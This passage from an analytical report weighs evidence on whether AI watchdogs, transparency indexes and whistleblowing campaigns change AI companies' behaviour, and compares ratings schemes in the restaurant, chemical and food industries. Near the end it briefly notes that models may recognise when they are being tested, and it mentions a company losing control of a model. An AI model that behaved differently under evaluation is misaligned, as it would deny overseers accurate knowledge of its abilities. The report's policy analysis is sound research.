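Pressure from critics may well have led Google to publish its first model card sooner, though Google had always intended to publish one. The card came within weeks of the complaints and about two months earlier than Google's own explanation required, since the model did not become generally available until June. The second card supplied some of what critics had found missing from the first.

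An industry-wide cause is less likely because other companies were not publishing more promptly at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. No new law required Google's card either. The EU's rules were still months away, and they require little public disclosure. The remaining alternative explanation is that Google simply finished the document in April, which only its internal records could rule out.

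The pressure continued after Google published the card in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The letter came too late to have prompted the card, but it could have made Google more careful with later models.

Google's later record is mixed. It published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that summer, but in February 2026 it released the Deep Think upgrade a week before publishing any safety results. Google seems to have learned that people notice a missing card, but there is no sign that the criticism changed how it tests its models.

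### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report a danger or a breach of the rules, who will investigate, and what protection employees will get. On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign urging AI companies to publish these policies. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed its call, including former employees of AI companies. At the launch, OpenAI was the only leading developer that had published its policy, according to AIWI (2025).

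OpenAI's publication came in October 2024, nine months before the campaign, so it can't count as one of the campaign's successes. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* links the publication to the row over the company's non-disclosure agreements. Insiders had complained that the agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, which OpenAI denied.

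AIWI seems to have had more success with Anthropic, judging by the timing. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in November, Anthropic still said its whistleblowing policy was private, but it published one in December. The December policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not released. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed an important promise whose breach employees could have reported.

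AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish its policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. There was no scandal, but the claim about regulators is doubtful. SB 53, which included new protections for whistleblowers, was about to take effect on 1 January, and Anthropic published its plan for complying with it in the same week as the policy. SB 53 requires companies to inform their employees, and apparently not the public, so Anthropic still went further than it had to. But its lawyers were already working on the subject, which would have made this a convenient time to agree to AIWI's request.

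AIWI assessed OpenAI's three-page Raising Concerns Policy and sent the company its criticisms. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a thirteen-page version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly meets eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. For example, OpenAI now treats AI safety as a separate category of concern, which includes violations of its Preparedness Framework. It also promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to send an update within 30 days.

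OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the criticisms arrived, so the campaign may not have caused the changes. AIWI reported this itself, although it weakens its own case. The match between the recommendations and the new text doesn't prove influence either, because AIWI based its assessment on international standards and EU law. A competent lawyer who had never heard of the campaign might have made many of the same changes. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) explained the policy by the need for rigorous debate about AI and did not mention the campaign. The new policy refers to SB 53 and links to the California attorney general's page for whistleblowers. The Information also cited new laws, along with the 2024 scandal, as background to the policy.

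Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published their policies in late January 2026, and Mistral had not done so when AIWI last checked in December. One company, which AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter about the campaign. SB 53 applies to Google, Meta and xAI as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the campaign targeted all of them, so neither the law nor the campaign alone explains why only OpenAI and Anthropic published. Perhaps those two were more willing, and the law and the campaign together gave them a reason to act.

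### Whether the policies protect anyone

Publishing a reporting policy has some value even if the company's conduct stays the same. Many of the current and former staff AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system, and one employee said it felt uncomfortable to ask. Anyone can now read OpenAI's policy without alerting a manager.

It is much harder to tell whether employees are safer. AIWI's *AI Companies* distinguishes publishing a policy from publishing its results, such as how many reports a company received, what it did about them, and how many of the people who made them later left. No leading AI company regularly publishes such results. Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting system and review it internally and externally, but has not promised to publish the results.

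In January 2026, the month it announced the new policy, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, which is itself a warning to other staff.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, two days after its president signed the White House accord on outside assessment. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, but they deny acting outside their jobs. One had been a contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. Another says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as proof that a company's promises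 mean little. That overstates the public evidence, since OpenAI's policy has always forbidden staff to reveal trade secrets. But if the researchers' account is right, the policy did not help them much.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These episodes each cover a few months. The longest-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. A company scores one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, only some of which concern safety. The subjects range from training data and energy use to risk tests and rules for users.

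| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

(Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but only the figures above add up to their published average.)

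The average transparency score rose and then fell sharply, but the researchers changed their method both times, so the scores may not reflect real changes in transparency. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and fourteen did. In these reports, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise.

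The index provides the best evidence that an outside assessor changed what AI companies disclose. The new information appeared in documents that companies were asked to write for the index, so it is hard to think of another reason why they would have published it then. Some disclosures were minor, such as confirmation that a company had used no human labour to create its training data. Others covered details that developers often keep private, such as how much computing power they had used.

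The 2025 edition is much harder to compare with the earlier ones. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made several stricter. They also added companies that disclose very little. The average for the six companies that appear in all three editions rose from 36 to 54 and then fell to 43, a smaller fall than in the headline figures. But AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of the improvement since 2023. The average for the other four, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rose from 44.5 to 52 and then fell to 38.

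Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, so stricter questions don't explain everything. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power and explained in some detail how it enforced its rules for users. In 2025 it did not name the provider and said much less about enforcement. Meta published a technical report for its Llama 2 model but not for Llama 4.

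Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. This affects the scores, because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote. The index worked well in 2024 largely because companies cooperated, and the researchers had no way to make them do so again.

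The index's creators are fairly cautious about what drives companies' scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* argues that a company's score mostly reflects how much that company cares about transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid ranking very low but have no reason to aim for a high rank. They see the results of AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM as evidence that the index improves incentives. All three sell mainly to businesses, which may ask where a model's training data came from.

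IBM's results fit that explanation well. It earned the highest score in the index's history, yet it never published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul and got an F from the Midas Project. Of the two assessments, it apparently responded only to the one that could help it win customers.

Wan and colleagues also say their work prompted some of the new disclosures about how companies protect model weights. Eight of the thirteen companies they studied disclosed this, whereas the earlier study of the White House commitments found nothing public from 11 of 16. Their work may have had some effect, but the two counts don't measure its size, because only six companies appear in both studies and the criteria differ.

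### What happened in each case

The table sorts the main episodes by what happened afterwards. "Changed" means an organisation or its leaders acted differently, "changed on paper" means they published something, and "reversed" means they withdrew or weakened a commitment.

| Episode | Outcome | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control | Changed | Two attorneys general, with pressure from nonprofits and Musk's lawsuit |
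| Greg Brockman's second $25 million donation | Changed | Employees' objections |
| OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 | Changed | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| The super PAC vendor's use of the Acutus news site | Changed, by the PAC's account | A watchdog's investigation |
| Safety frameworks at ten Seoul signatories | Changed on paper | The governments' deadline, then new laws |
| The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Changed on paper | Google's existing plan, probably hastened by critics |
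| Whistleblowing policies at OpenAI and Anthropic | Changed on paper | SB 53 and the campaign, in unknown proportions |
| Six Seoul signatories with an F | Mostly unchanged | |
| The demand that Cognition publish a safety policy | Unchanged, as far as is known | |
| Safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Unchanged | |
| xAI's limit on lying | Reversed | Unclear, possibly the risk of fines under SB 53 |
| Pause pledges at four companies | Reversed | Competition, by some of the companies' own account |

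The Acutus case is the clearest success for a watchdog, because Leading the Future probably would not have ended the vendor's contract without the investigation. But the case concerned political tactics and did not affect how anyone tests or releases a model.

In the other cases where a company changed its conduct, someone else had more direct power over it than the watchdogs did. Attorneys general could block OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI's researchers could leave. No case in the table shows a company delaying a model or adding a safeguard because a watchdog had complained.

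Even binding conditions may lead companies to do only the minimum. OpenAI's agreement with California required its nonprofit to appoint, within a year, another director who did not also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, notes that the nonprofit did so about six weeks before the deadline, bringing the number of such directors to two out of eleven. It concludes that OpenAI met the requirement but not its intent. Still, OpenAI did make the required appointment, while the six companies that received an F did less about their frameworks.

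### Promises that weakened while more people were watching

Most organisations that monitor AI companies started this work in 2024 or later. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their pause pledges. A critic could reasonably say that monitoring failed where it mattered most, since these were the promises most likely to cost a company money.

Watchdogs can reply that the promises would have weakened further without outside scrutiny. Parts of the new policies support this. OpenAI must say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards to match a rival's, and Anthropic added an outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. Neither company had an obvious commercial reason to include these terms. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule against releasing anything above "medium risk", and experts disagreed about whether the revision as a whole was a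 step back. Fortune (2025) reported that some praised the company for publishing it voluntarily and describing risks more clearly. OpenAI would have had less reason to do either if it had expected nobody to read the policy.

The argument that watchdog pressure restrains AI companies is hard to test because it fits any outcome. If a promise survives, watchdogs can take the credit, and if it doesn't, they can say that things would have been worse without them. Comparing companies doesn't help much, because those that ignore watchdogs most, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, never had a pause pledge to weaken.

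Comparing different promises by the same company is a useful way to test whether monitoring helps. If it does, companies should stick longer to the promises that outsiders check. In 2025 OpenAI met 60% of the transparency index's indicators on risks and 80% of those on safeguards built into the model, both of which watchdogs follow closely, but none of those on computing power. This is weak evidence that monitoring helps, because companies also have commercial reasons to keep their computing power secret, and regulators ask about risks too.

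Watchdogs could produce better evidence of their influence. Before contacting a company, they could write down what they expect it to do over the next six months without pressure, and publish the prediction afterwards. A watchdog that scores 20 or more companies could send draft scores to a randomly chosen half a few months before the rest, and see whether that half disclosed more in the meantime. Lawsuits may also help. If a court makes OpenAI produce its internal messages about a disputed release, the public could learn whether anyone at the company had mentioned a watchdog before it decided what to do.

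## What comparable campaigns and ratings achieved in other industries

Researchers who study restaurants, factories and food companies have been better able to tell whether ratings and pledges change what businesses do. They could compare hundreds or thousands of businesses, only some of which had been rated or had made a pledge, and they often had a measure of conduct that didn't come from company publicity. Their findings are mixed, and one of the most famous has not held up well.

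### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County inspectors had scored restaurant kitchens for years, but customers had learned little about the results. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to turn the scores into letter-grade cards for restaurant windows, with an A for 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

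In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They found that hygiene scores rose by 5.3% where restaurants had to display a hygiene grade card, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Compulsory cards then raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and reduced it by about 1% at those with a C.

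Some of the higher scores came from lenient inspectors. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have scored 89. To get a measure that inspectors couldn't influence, they looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that people nearly always catch from food. They estimated that compulsory cards reduced these admissions by 20%.

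*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited that figure in 61% of the debates about restaurant grading it examined. The paper also extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, and admissions were already falling when the first cards went up. Applying the original method to neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading, produced the same "effect". The paper did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

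Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result, but accepted that the decline in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the decline in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have had benefits beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, replied that those benefits would have had to reach ten counties at once and equally. They pointed instead to the reforms that followed the outbreak, which is a much more convincing explanation. The outbreak's main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch.

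New York City's experience is more encouraging, but the evidence compares one city with its surroundings, as did the evidence that misled people about Los Angeles. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports that the city's rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after it introduced grades.

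Grades may also work less well when businesses can choose whether to show them. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. The best A restaurants posted their grades less often than weaker A restaurants, perhaps because they felt no need to prove themselves. In Los Angeles, scores rose by 3.9% even where display was voluntary, but owners may have expected it to become compulsory.

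### Ratings of large companies

AI watchdogs have more in common with KLD Research & Analytics, a private firm that rated companies' social and environmental conduct for investors, than with restaurant inspectors, who can enter the kitchens they inspect.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred firms, using an expansion of KLD's coverage that gave some firms their first rating. They expected poor ratings to provoke the strongest response, especially from firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Poorly rated firms did later improve their environmental performance more than others. Some of this could be chance, since firms often do better after an unusually bad year, but comparing them with other firms should reduce that problem.

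Praise may have the opposite effect. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes research on KLD's first ratings, in the early 1990s, which found that a favourable rating led firms to perform worse afterwards. KLD also identified bad conduct better than good. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the "concerns" it listed summarised a firm's past environmental record fairly well and slightly predicted future pollution and violations, while the "strengths" predicted neither.

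These results suggest that an AI index should influence the lowest-rated companies most. But the six companies that got an F for their Seoul commitments have so far mostly carried on as before. This may be because KLD rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones, whereas no comparable group of investors is known to use AI safety grades.

Ratings can also influence companies that haven't been rated. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that unrated manufacturers changed their behaviour as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in highly regulated industries. Managers who expect their company to be rated eventually may start making improvements beforehand.

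Ranking Digital Rights, a small nonprofit, has scored large internet and telecoms companies since 2015 on their published policies on privacy and free expression. It sends companies its preliminary findings so that they can object or supply missing evidence before publication. Companies have improved many of the policies it scores, but there is little evidence about how much the scores contributed. It chose the largest companies, which also faced new privacy laws, journalists and angry users, and there is no good group of similar unranked companies to compare them with. Its record does show that a small nonprofit can keep scoring powerful technology companies for years.

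### Protests and share prices

Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, argues that protests against companies substantially reduce their sales, profits and share prices. She was presenting one side of a debate and chose strong examples, such as a 4.7% fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s.

Part of her evidence is an analysis, with a colleague, of 342 protests against listed American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price, from 20 days before the protest to five days after, with the price they would have expected given the movement of the whole market. On average, shares did about 1% worse than expected. The shortfall was only 0.4% when they excluded protests that coincided with other important company news, such as a takeover or a lawsuit.

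The effect on returns varied widely between protests. Other things being equal, returns were about four percentage points lower when a protest concerned workers and about 5.6 points lower when it concerned consumers. Neither the number of protesters nor a boycott made a clear difference. Companies lost more when the protest received more coverage, but those that had already received a lot of press attention in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults.

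That is discouraging for AI watchdogs, because the leading AI companies get enormous press coverage and investors may learn little from another allegation. A missing risk assessment also doesn't threaten a company's sales or labour supply the way a dispute with customers or workers does. The analysis measured only investors' reactions over a few weeks, not whether companies changed their conduct. An executive who expects a 1% dip in the share price might wait for it to recover.

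### Pledges with and without outside checks

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is probably the closest precedent for the AI companies' voluntary commitments. The industry's American trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to work to reduce its pollution but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for doing badly.

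King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using the toxic releases that factories must report to a federal database. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and products. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to join.

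The comparison is imperfect because members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after the programme began, possibly because critics turned their attention to them. But there is no sign in these data that members improved because they had promised to. Later researchers accounted more carefully for firms choosing whether to join, and they also found no benefit from membership in the programme's early years.

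King and Lenox contrasted this with the American nuclear industry, whose safety association was backed by a regulator. The association twice passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and suggested that journalists and campaign groups could help by publishing companies' performance. AI watchdogs are trying to do this, though King and Lenox warned that outsiders would find it very hard to become informed in industries without compulsory reporting.

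Animal welfare groups had more success with food companies' pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens by a set date. These pledges were easier to check because a company had either stopped by then or not. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition led by the Humane League, keeps a list of these pledges, asks companies for progress reports and publishes an annual count. In recent years it has reported that companies kept about nine in ten of the pledges that had fallen due.

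The groups that campaigned for the pledges produced that figure, relying heavily on what companies told them. Counting companies also gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket. Several large American grocers weakened or missed pledges due in 2025, which matters more for hen welfare than dozens of successes at small companies.

According to government statistics, cage-free hens rose from roughly a tenth of the American laying flock in 2016 to about 40% in 2024, so farms did change. However, California and several other states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens during those years. The campaigns deserve some credit for the change, and probably for some of the laws, but nobody can attribute the whole increase to companies keeping their commitments.

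### What made companies respond

Campaigns and ratings seem to have worked better when outsiders could measure the outcome, customers could switch to a competitor, the remedy was cheap and a regulator could step in.

| Case | Measurable outcome | Audience that could leave | Cheap remedy | Regulator in the background | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant cards | Yes | Diners | Often | Yes | Higher scores, but no proven health benefit |
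| KLD's environmental ratings | Yes | Some investors | For some firms | In some industries | Poorly rated firms improved most |
| Responsible Care | Yes, but the programme set no targets for it | Hardly any | For some firms | Not for the pledge itself | Members improved no faster |
| Cage-free pledges | Yes | Shoppers and food buyers | Moderately cheap | In some states | Most due pledges kept, by the campaigners' count |
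| Ranking Digital Rights | Only published policies | Hardly any | Yes, for disclosure | Increasingly | Better policies, but the cause is unclear |

The table covers too few cases to show which condition matters most or whether a campaign needs all four. AI companies meet some of the conditions only partly.

Measurement is the biggest difficulty. Chemical plants had to report their emissions in pounds, under the same rules, whether or not they had made a promise, while AI companies choose many of their own tests. Most of the harm that safety frameworks are meant to prevent has not happened, so nobody can count it. The closest equivalent to a chemical release would be an incident in which a company loses control of a model. If companies had to report these incidents publicly under a common definition, watchdogs could compare them, but the reports that California now collects are confidential.

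Customers can switch chatbots in a few minutes, but switching doesn't help if every supplier has the same fault. Someone who left OpenAI because it had weakened its pause pledge would have found that Anthropic, Google and Meta had weakened theirs too. Diners in Los Angeles saw a restaurant's hygiene grade at the door, when they were deciding where to eat, and could usually find another restaurant with an A. AI safety grades, by contrast, appear in long reports that most customers will never open.

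The idea that ratings work best when problems are cheap to fix fits the record of AI companies quite well. A Los Angeles restaurant lost five points for keeping food at the wrong temperature and two for a dirty toilet, and the manager could fix either in a day. An AI company can publish a missing policy almost as easily, and getting companies to do so is most of what watchdogs have achieved. Holding back a finished model costs far more, and the evidence from other industries gives little reason to expect that a bad grade alone would make a company do it.

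**The threat of regulation** has become more credible since California, New York, Illinois and the European Union passed laws on AI safety. This should make watchdogs more effective, if AI companies behave like the manufacturers that Sharkey and Bromley studied. But the penalties are still weak compared with those in the nuclear industry, where a power company that ignored its safety association could face a shutdown. California's SB 53 allows only fines that a large developer could easily afford.

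### Where the comparison fails

All these studies measured average improvement, which is the right measure for restaurants. If nine in ten kitchens become cleaner, fewer people should fall ill, even if the tenth stays dirty. For the most serious AI dangers, the least careful company may matter more than the average. A campaign that persuaded nine of ten developers to adopt good safeguards could still fail if the tenth released a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

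There are also probably too few AI companies for a study like those above to detect a moderate effect from watchdogs. The leading developers number perhaps a dozen, and they watch each other closely, so a change at one can easily influence the rest. Jin and Leslie had data on more than 13,000 restaurants and still drew a conclusion about health that later data overturned.

Food inspectors can also use the same checklist until somebody finds a better one, because a safe temperature for chicken is the same every year, but a test for dangerous AI abilities may become useless once models can all pass it or can recognise that they are being tested. AI watchdogs therefore have to keep changing their indicators, which makes it harder to tell whether a company has improved.

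AI companies may be easier to influence through their employees than companies in these other industries, because an AI company's best researchers are much harder to replace than a cook who objects to a restaurant's hygiene. A watchdog might therefore get a stronger response by writing its grades for people choosing between job offers than by writing them for shoppers. None of these studies examined a rating aimed at employees, although protests about workers' concerns were among those that hurt share prices most.
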